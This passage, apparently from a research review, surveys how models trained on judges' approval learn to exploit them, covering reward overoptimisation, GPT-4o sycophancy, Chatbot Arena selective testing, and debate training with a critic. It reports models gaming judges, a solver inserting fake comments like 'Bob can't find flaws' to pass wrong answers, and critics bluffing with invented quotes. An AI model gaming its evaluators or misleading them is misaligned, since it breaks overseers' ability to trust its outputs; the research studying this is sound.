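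In most of these experiments, the researchers decided which answer each debater would defend. This makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice, because a consultant who defends a randomly chosen answer is wrong half of the time, and a judge who always believes it will be right only 50% of the time. When Kenton and colleagues counted only sessions in which the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself, the consultant was right on 84% of the questions where nothing was hidden, so a judge could be right 84% of the time by always believing it.

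When the stronger model chose which answer to defend, debate no longer had a consistent advantage in overall accuracy. On the hidden-article questions, judges were more accurate with a consultant than with a debate. But they were about equally likely to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong, and they were much better at rejecting a wrong answer when an opponent argued against it. If the stronger model is usually right, this benefit barely affects overall accuracy. It matters a great deal in training, because a model that keeps winning with the same wrong answer will learn to repeat it.

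When positions are assigned, a dishonest debater also can't choose which falsehood to defend. The researchers supplied the false statements about supersonic aircraft and wanted them to sound plausible, but they weren't searching for falsehoods that a particular judge could never detect. A debater trained over many thousands of debates could find such falsehoods by trial and error. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* acknowledges that its results concern average performance, not the worst case.

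The debaters also weren't under much pressure to mislead judges. Developers had already trained most of these models to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending falsehoods, and nobody rewarded them for winning. Khan and colleagues chose the best of 16 arguments, which applies some pressure to persuade, but much less than training the model itself. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), debaters trained with current models and protocols learn to hack the judge by default, unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

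## What does a model learn when it is trained on a judge's approval?

When a developer uses a judge's verdicts as rewards, each verdict changes the model slightly. Over thousands of verdicts, a type of answer that the judge occasionally rewards by mistake can become the model's usual answer. The simplest case has one model in training, one judge and no opponent.

### How training finds an error

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the policy writes several responses to the same question and the judge scores each one. The algorithm makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The responses vary at random, so a few will be wrong in a way the judge overlooks. The algorithm reinforces these as it would right answers, so the policy produces more of them. The judge then accepts more of them, which reinforces them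 further.

An error can spread this way only if the policy already makes it sometimes and the judge sometimes accepts it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) call the product of these two rates exposure. Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per training step. If 2% of them are worthless in one way and the judge accepts 60% of those, it rewards about three per step. If 0.3% are worthless in another way and the judge accepts 90% of those, it rewards fewer than one per step on average. The first error should spread sooner, although the judge accepts a larger share of the responses with the second.

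Lyu and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems against seven AI judges. They tracked 14 kinds of response that contained no real mathematics but that some judges accepted. The model learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind of response with the highest exposure spread first in all 12 of those runs, while the kind the judge accepted most often spread first in only six.

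Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO weights each response by how far its reward is from the group average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the judge accepts one response out of eight, that response gets a weight of about 2.5, but if it accepts six, each gets only about 0.5. On a hard problem, a trick may be the only response the judge accepts, so it gets the larger weight. The judge's errors therefore affect training most on problems the policy is unlikely to solve correctly.

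A judge can also have a glaring flaw that a particular policy never exploits. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model belonged to the 14 worthless kinds, so Lyu and colleagues first had to train the model on examples of them. In three runs without such examples, the model did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. Exposure predicts only which error spreads first. In several runs, another kind that the judge accepted more often later replaced it.

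### When more optimisation makes the result worse

Before researchers could watch single errors spread, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes overall as a developer optimises harder against an imperfect reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. This model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and the study used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

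The researchers optimised against the smaller models in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the rewards change the policy itself. Either way, the responses move away from those of the starting model, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far. With d as the square root of that divergence, the true reward followed

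d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The starting model's true reward counts as zero. The constant α describes how quickly optimisation raises true reward at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, best-of-n selection gives a true reward of 0.9 at d = 1. The reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to the starting model's level at d = 10. The smaller reward model's own score rises throughout.

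Those constants only illustrate the shape. The divergence for best-of-n selection is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion responses to each question. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 responses per question, where d is about 3.2. They had chosen the formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, so the larger experiment tested how well it extrapolated.

The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where log d equals α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at a d of about 20, and the reward returns to zero at about 55. Peaking at a higher d doesn't make reinforcement learning safer than best-of-n sampling, because each method has its own constants and reinforcement learning needs much more divergence for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against the smaller model's score instead of d, the two methods looked much more alike.

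Random error in the reward model alone would not explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the model's score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average then has an expected true reward only 1 point above average, because half of the apparent gain is luck. But a higher score still means a better response on average, however hard the developer selects for high scores.

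Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward fell more slowly. A larger policy exploited the reward model about as much as a smaller one, but the experiment compared only two sizes.

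Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%, so adding data raises the best achievable reward slowly. The trend was much the same when random noise had changed a third of the labels.

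All these experiments measure how badly a reward model imitates its judge, a larger model that is treated as always right. They leave out a second source of error, the judge's own mistakes. If people approve of a confident falsehood, a reward model that imitates them perfectly will give it a high score too. Gao and colleagues name this omission as the main limitation of their work.

### School mathematics without an answer key

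Mathematics problems have known answers, so the judge can be checked as well. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The AI judges, which didn't change during training, saw each problem and solution but not the right answer. Wang checked the policies' answers to 200 other problems against the answer key, which played no part in the reward.

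The table shows how the smaller policy changed over 150 training steps.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
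| OLMo, 7 billion | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

Training made the policy more convincing to every judge, but its answers did not become more correct with any of them. Most of the wrong answers that judges accepted were ordinary-looking solutions with a faulty set-up or an arithmetic slip. In one, the larger policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted it. A weak solver makes such mistakes often, so the policy was naturally exposed to them without needing special examples.

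Within each family of models, the policy fooled the larger judge less, but size did not predict much across families. During training, the share of wrong answers accepted by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge rose from 16% to 47%, while the share accepted by the OLMo judge of the same size rose from 27% to 89%. Across all 12 pairings of a policy with a judge, policies tended to have less success against judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

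As a control, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judges do seem to be the reason it failed to improve when they set the reward. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. In the case where acceptance rose from 57% to 91%, the policy might therefore have failed to improve even with a perfect judge. The drops in accuracy, especially those to 9% and 2%, are harder to explain without the judges, since the policy lost little or no accuracy when the answer key set the reward.

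Accuracy measured during training could have misled a developer. In that pairing, the share of right answers among the policy's training responses rose from 24% to a peak of 39%, which looks like learning. Wang checked the policy after 50 steps and found that it was mostly giving its most likely answer more often. Its random samples had become 13 points more accurate, but its most likely answers had barely changed.

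The 12 pairings are a small sample, with two to four runs each, and they aren't independent because they share policies and judges. Wang can't separate the effect of a judge's quality from that of the gap in ability between judge and policy, although two comparisons planned in advance went against the idea that a wider gap protects the judge. The judges also had to answer yes or no without working through the problem first, and the training didn't penalise the policy for drifting from its starting point. A developer would probably use a stronger judge and such a penalty.

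### When people give the approval

Models can learn to exploit human judges too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions and write programs, using an imperfect reward like those developers use in practice. They concluded that this reward led the models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong.

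As a control, the researchers rewarded the model only for being correct. Its correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, nothing rewarded the model for explaining itself well, so people found its explanations unconvincing and often said they were unsure. Either approval or correctness can therefore rise without the other. A developer who judged the two models by approval would have seen little benefit from rewarding correctness.

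Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what pleases them, is the best-known result of rewarding approval. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's model at the time, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later, fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

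The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish measurements of each change's effect. The case therefore supports the idea that training on approval can encourage sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

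How the problem got past OpenAI's checks is better documented. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the signals from users were positive. The trial measured approval from the same kind of judge whose approval had shaped the model. If users' ratings favour flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in both training and the trial, so a good result in the trial is little evidence that the result in training was sound.

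### Votes on a leaderboard

Developers also compete for approval in public. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that the scores influence billions of dollars of investment. The site is an aggregation mechanism in which the voters are the judges and the developers are the participants who want to win.

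The votes become scores through the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a number and assumes that the difference between two numbers determines how often one beats the other. On the scale used for chess ratings, a model that is D points ahead should win a share of votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the votes, and an 11-point lead means 51.6%. The site fits the scores to all the votes at once, so it can rank two models that voters have never compared directly, as long as both have been compared with some of the same other models.

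In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that a few companies had an unfair advantage because they could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the published score even if the versions are equally good. If ten identical versions each get a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

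LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. The company, now called Arena, put the advantage from testing many versions at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive after release. It said any developer may test several versions, subject to capacity, under a policy public since March 2024. It also said that the critics' figure of more than 100 points came from a simulation whose variance they had chosen arbitrarily. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

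The operators have the better argument about luck. A version that won because of a lucky sample of voters will lose its advantage with the next sample. But a developer who tests 27 versions with real differences can also find the one voters like best, and that version will keep its advantage as new votes come in. Arena says that any sizeable gain must come from substantial improvements to the model and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing, but this is right only if the version voters prefer is also better.

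The earlier experiments on style are a reason for doubt. In the detective-story debates run by Liu and colleagues, speeches that targeted a known bias would have won about 59% of verdicts between evenly matched sides. On the leaderboard's scale, that is a lead of roughly 60 points, several times Arena's estimate of the effect of selective testing. Voters who compare chatbots may react more or less strongly to style, but collecting more votes won't remove whatever effect it has.

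Singh and colleagues offer some evidence that developers can learn voters' tastes. Training a model on data from Arena improved its results on a related test, ArenaHard, by up to 112% in relative terms, which they interpret as overfitting to the site. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes, so the figure doesn't show what would happen on the leaderboard. The objection is fair. The experiment shows that a model learns something about this kind of contest from Arena's data, but not whether it learns to be more useful in general or to please a crowd.

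### Why some models learn well from wrong rewards

Not every error in a reward does this much damage. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that cheap judges can train models nearly as well as expensive ones. They trained models on medical, legal and financial tasks, using 12 AI judges that checked responses against a list of criteria. Three leading models then scored the results. Models trained with judges chosen by two low-cost methods scored on average 1 to 3 points out of 100 lower than those trained with the best judge tried. The grading cost about 99% less than it would have with the leading models.

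The theory of random error predicts this kind of tolerance. The earlier judge accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If its errors depend on nothing else about the answer, a right answer earns 0.30 more than a wrong one on average. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the 0.50 that even a wrong answer earns on average cancels out and only the difference matters. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) shows that with random errors, the policy keeps learning as long as this difference is above zero. A smaller difference mainly slows learning. At zero the policy drifts, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers.

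Experiments with artificial noise partly support this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model's accuracy on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. When they reversed half of the rewards, so that right and wrong answers were equally likely to be rewarded, the model learned nothing.

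*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random errors in a checker with errors that the model being trained can trigger. The researchers planted one type of error at a time in an otherwise perfect checker for arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. They then made the checker accept any response that contained a particular word. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when that word was a polite opening and fell to 0.6% when it was associated with programming, compared with 85.6% after training with the perfect checker.

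The two words did different amounts of harm because the model associated them with different habits. When a response began politely, the model usually still worked through the sum, but with the programming word it wrote imitation computer code and made up the output. Rewarding the polite word stopped the policy from improving, since it already had full marks, while rewarding the programming word taught it to stop doing arithmetic.

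The checker's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues tested one checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer and another that accepted them on only one side. The second made fewer errors at the start but did more harm, because it consistently pushed the trained model's answers in one direction.

Rejecting correct answers was much less dangerous. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to do the arithmetic in Chinese. Learning started slowly, but the model still had to answer correctly to earn the reward.

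### Does the kind of error explain the disagreement?

The distinction between random and exploitable errors explains the worst failures well, and it fits a result from the study of cheap judges. Two judges agreed equally often with the leading models on hard medical tasks, scoring about 0.76 on a common measure of agreement. Training with one of them produced some of the best policies. The other judge was a copy of the model being trained, and the resulting policy did worse than before training. A copy is likely to approve the same mistakes the policy makes, though Plesner and colleagues didn't test which errors caused the failure.

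Their favourable results have a similar weakness, because the leading models that scored the policies may share biases with the judges used in training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against judges that reason before answering also fooled the stronger reference judge. If something similar happened in the medical and legal tasks, the scores would overstate how well cheap judges work. Two human experts checked 50 of one reference judge's verdicts and found no errors. That is reassuring about ordinary responses, but it is weaker evidence about the unusual ones that training can produce.

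However, random errors can sometimes do a lot of harm. In the study that reversed rewards, a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of them were wrong, although in theory the errors should at most have slowed learning. Another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Training in that study lasted a fixed time and included a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Slower learning lowers final performance if the developer stops training before the policy catches up.

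Some errors fall between the two kinds because they follow a pattern but the policy can't trigger them. For example, incomplete tests for computer programs raised the training reward by about 8 points in one study without affecting accuracy on new problems. Answer keys made from the model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 9.8 points on average when every key was wrong. Both results are milder than the collapses that exploitable errors can cause, so whether the policy can trigger an error seems to matter more than whether the error follows a pattern.

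The evidence that training can tolerate noisy rewards comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. One Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test when trained with completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about why. The Qwen model may have seen the test questions before, or training may have strengthened useful habits it already had. In either case, good results with noisy rewards don't prove that a model learned from the correct part of the reward.

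A judge's error that is harmless at first may become exploitable, because training changes what the policy tends to write. One AI judge in the survey caught a smaller share of wrong answers as the models writing them became stronger, falling from 68% to 17%. That comparison used separate models rather than one model in training, but a policy that improves could have the same effect.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that a developer's observations during training are not, in general, enough to identify which wrong answers the judge accepts. The developer also needs separate information about correctness, such as an audit of a sample of answers. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a perfect checker at every tenth step was enough to make learning slower where it would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing a collapse required using the perfect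 checker at every second step, and even then the policy usually kept the habit that the faulty checker had rewarded while also learning to do correct arithmetic.

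## Does training with an opponent stop the exploitation of the judge?

In debate, the model in training faces an opponent that has a reason to expose mistakes the judge keeps overlooking. But the same judge decides the opponent's reward, so the opponent can learn to exploit the judge too.

### Early evidence from hidden stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. Two copies of the model defended different answers, and each received a higher reward when the judge ended up more confident in its answer. Training made the judge's verdicts 4 percentage points more accurate. Models trained in a similar way to argue without an opponent became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

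By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start, while consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. When a different model judged the same speeches, it largely agreed with the original judge about which versions of the debater were most persuasive (correlation 0.98). It agreed much less about the consultants (0.51), which suggests that the consultants had learned what worked on the original judge in particular.

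The debaters' replies to each other added little to the judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading speeches by two consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments. Most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing the case for both answers. Because Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers that debaters defended, their experiment couldn't show whether debate training teaches a model to choose right answers.

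### One model in two roles

A team at Google DeepMind tested whether training with an opponent stops a model from exploiting its judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both sides. As Alice, it solved competition mathematics problems, and as Bob, it criticised Alice's solutions. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the problem, the solution and the critique, then decided whether Alice's final answer was right. This judge stayed the same throughout training.

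The judge voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. If six votes accepted her answer, she got 0.75 and he got 0.25. Both rewards updated the same model. Working alone, the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems. The model being trained started slightly below the judge's level and soon overtook it, much as a new model might overtake the older one supervising it.

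The researchers had the right answers but kept them out of the debate rewards. They used them to check both Alice's accuracy and the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge accepts a right answers and rejects b, and accepts c wrong answers and rejects d. The researchers scored the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

(ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)],

which is 1 if every verdict is correct and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

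The coefficient falls when a judge starts accepting almost everything, even if most of its verdicts are still correct. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. It gives 84 correct verdicts, and its coefficient is 0.61. If it later accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones, it still gives 72 correct verdicts, but its coefficient falls to 0.20.

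### What the critic changed

When Alice trained without a critic, her reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient fell. Her accuracy on new problems rose at first, then declined. When she trained with Bob as the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and her accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| What decided the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
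| Judge, with critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but the researchers acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

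The lasting accuracy matters more than the 2 extra points because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training at the right moment. However, some of the stability may have come from slower training. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Both could have delayed exploitation even if Bob's critiques were useless.

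Alice's solutions also suggest that Bob helped. Without him, she learned to add comments impersonating Bob or the judge. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. In one problem, a secretary types nine letters from the top of a pile as they arrive, and the solver must count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice assumed that the ninth letter would always be typed first after lunch, overlooking that the secretary might have typed it already or might receive it later. She answered 128 instead of 704, added "Bob can't find flaws", and convinced the judge.

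Alice's late solutions in the debate runs didn't contain these tricks, though she still took mathematical shortcuts. In one debate, she found the minimum of an expression using a value that no three positive numbers could produce. Bob pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge rejected her answer.

### Weakening the judge

The researchers then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, Alice exploited this judge sooner. Adding a critic made the judge more reliable and Alice more accurate, and letting Alice rebut the critic improved both further. Training with the weakened judge, a critique and a rebuttal produced a policy almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique alone. A rebuttal didn't help the normal judge, perhaps because a single critique had already kept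 it reliable.

The arguments that produced this improvement were often poor. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Alice answered in capital letters and accused him of misconduct. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it could read her reply.

### When the critic takes over

All these results depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, he exploited the judge's verbosity bias by writing longer and longer critiques, and won almost every case. Alice's accuracy collapsed, so the researchers think judge hacking will probably happen by default unless developers restrict the players.

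A critic can mislead the judge quite often before training stops working, because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong answers, as it does with random errors. In an invented example, a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Bob, the critic, then learns to exaggerate, and the judge accepts only 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 80% of Alice's answers are right, the share of correct verdicts falls from 84% to 43%. But the judge is still 25 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, so Alice still has a reason to be right. If Bob wins nearly every case whatever she writes, that difference almost disappears.

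Telling Bob to be honest didn't prevent this. His usual instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions, but he got more reward whenever the judge rejected one. He often conceded early in training but rarely later. Training on the reward also taught Alice to ignore instructions to give wrong answers, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before.

Bob also has the advantage of choosing his attack after seeing Alice's finished solution, which has to withstand whatever he chooses. The post announcing *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* partly defends this arrangement on the grounds that a developer would keep only Alice's first answer when deploying the model, so Bob may exaggerate or even lie if the pressure improves her answers. This defence works only as long as his attacks succeed more often against wrong answers than against right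 ones.

Word limits help preserve that difference, but a strict limit could restrict an honest critic more than a bluffing one and let subtle errors through. Bob can call a solution catastrophically flawed in a few words, while explaining a subtle error in a long proof may take several paragraphs.

A further experiment suggests that Bob could assess Alice's solutions better than he could convince the judge of his assessments. He learned to classify the solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the researchers used the answer key to reward him, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

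It is also unclear how a developer would choose the limit without an answer key. She could notice a critic that wins almost every case, but she might mistake a milder imbalance for valid criticism.

### Why a similar experiment went differently

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time, also on competition mathematics. Debate training made solutions more accurate. With a weak judge, the improvement was between that from training without a critic and that from training on the answer key. But the critic learned to exploit the judge, which increasingly rejected right answers. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in its closing statement, when the solver could no longer reply. These results come from a single random seed, but they fit the invented example above, in which a judge gets much worse but still rewards right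 answers more than wrong ones.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that the problems in the other experiment were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, which may be why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly 570 words). This explanation is plausible, because if 95% of solutions are right, a critic can win only 5% of cases honestly and has to bluff to win more. But DeepMind's critic also took over with harder problems and no word limit, so easy problems aren't necessary for bluffing.

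Wells and colleagues blamed the failure on the rules of the game, under which the critic gains only from rejection and has the last word. DeepMind's Bob played under both rules in the main experiment, yet the judge stayed reliable for most of training, so those rules alone don't explain the failure either.

Critique length fits both sets of results better. The critic in Wells and colleagues' experiment could write up to 768 tokens per turn, nearly four times DeepMind's longest limit, and it had two turns in the four-turn version. The quality of the judge probably mattered too. Wells and colleagues saw the same decline with a stronger judge, but it was slower, and DeepMind's weakened judge was easy to mislead even with word limits. A direct test would be to rerun the Wells experiment with critiques of at most 100 words and everything else unchanged.

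### Does the critic need training?

In some preliminary runs, the DeepMind team trained only the solver, which would avoid the trouble that training the critic causes. The fixed critics did no better than having no critic, and the team concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver.

Researchers at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, found little benefit from optimising the critic. They imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting those that did best with the judge. When they selected solutions without a critic, accuracy sometimes fell as the judge's approval rose. Adding a critic reduced this problem on programming tasks and formal proofs, but selecting the most damaging critiques rather than ordinary ones made almost no difference. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming tasks and visual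 puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main experiments, and its estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit. Selecting among 50 critiques also can't reveal a strategy that a critic would develop only over thousands of debates, whether that strategy is spotting subtle errors or bluffing. And Elasky and colleagues found that an untrained critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

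Another option is to train the critic without rewarding it for bluffing. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic must name one specific fault, and an outside checker decides whether the fault is real. When a model writes a biography, for example, the critic picks a claim that is probably false, and the checker compares it with Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. Writing in capital letters or at length doesn't increase the critic's reward.

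In eight-sentence biographies written by a model with 8 billion parameters, about 89% of the claims were correct after this training. A method that checked every claim reached about 87% and needed more than five times as many checks. A critic that learned during training also worked better than a fixed one. This method replaces the judge's opinion with something closer to an observed outcome, but only for faults that a checker can confirm. For example, a checker can use Wikipedia to confirm a birth date, but not to determine whether a biography treats its subject fairly.

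### Beyond mathematics

Arcadia Alignment argues that if debate training can't improve answers on checkable tasks such as mathematics, it almost certainly won't on tasks that are harder to judge. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence that it will work on those harder tasks, because a wrong solution usually contains a definite mistake that a critic can point to. Bad advice about a moral dilemma may not contain such a mistake, and the DeepMind team expects judges to find it harder to tell flattering or plausible arguments from sound ones in such cases.

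The mathematics experiment may have made the judge's task harder than necessary by having it rule on Alice's final answer. Flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer, so even when Bob found a real error, the judge might have had to solve the problem on its own. If the judge had only needed to assess the reasoning, it could have stopped at the error.

Another of DeepMind's results is more worrying for subjects other than mathematics. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, what the model learned about pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than the mathematics it learned. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn a trick on a few questions where the judge is easy to fool and then use it widely, including on subjects where nobody can check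 the answers.

For such subjects, the DeepMind team suggests replacing the answer key with a stronger AI judge that is kept out of training. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) shows why the results would be hard to interpret. It trains a critic together with a writer on open-ended tasks, using one AI model's judgments as rewards and, on one of its tests, a different model's judgments to measure success. A higher score on that test shows that the improvement isn't specific to the first judge, but part of it could still come from biases that the two models share, as in the study of cheap judges.

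## Does adding more judges remove the biases that can be exploited?

A developer who worries that a policy will learn one judge's weaknesses can have several judges score each response, hoping that a trick that fools one will fail on the others. A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 gives some support for this hope. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one judge doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. The majority of three judges is then right 78% of the time, and the majority of nine 90% of the time. As the panel grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100%.

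The theorem works in reverse when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, so a trick that usually fools a single judge fools a panel even more often. If a trick fools each of nine judges 30% of the time, independently, it fools the majority only 10% of the time. But if it fools each judge 60% of the time, it fools the majority 73% of the time, and adding judges would raise that figure further.

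### How many judges a panel is worth

If some questions fool most judges and others fool hardly any, the judges tend to be wrong on the same questions. The correlation of their errors, ρ, is 0 if one judge's errors are unrelated to another's and 1 if all the judges always err together. A formula from survey statistics uses it to calculate how many independent judges a panel of n judges is worth:

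n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from averaging numerical scores from judges whose errors all have the same variance. The average of n independent errors has 1/n of that variance. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the fraction is 1/n + ρ(n − 1)/n, which is one divided by the effective number above. This fraction never falls below ρ, so the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many judges the developer adds.

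| Correlation of errors | Three judges | Seven judges | Very many judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | No limit |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.68 | 1.27 | 1.38 | 1.47 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

The bottom two rows are close to what Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured when they formed juries by asking one model the same question several times. They tested the juries on LLMBar, 419 pairs of responses designed to mislead judges. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for models in the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

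Polling one model repeatedly is the least promising way to form a panel, because every vote shares that model's weaknesses. But Yang and colleagues found that juries of different models also did worse than independent judges would have.

### Panels of different models

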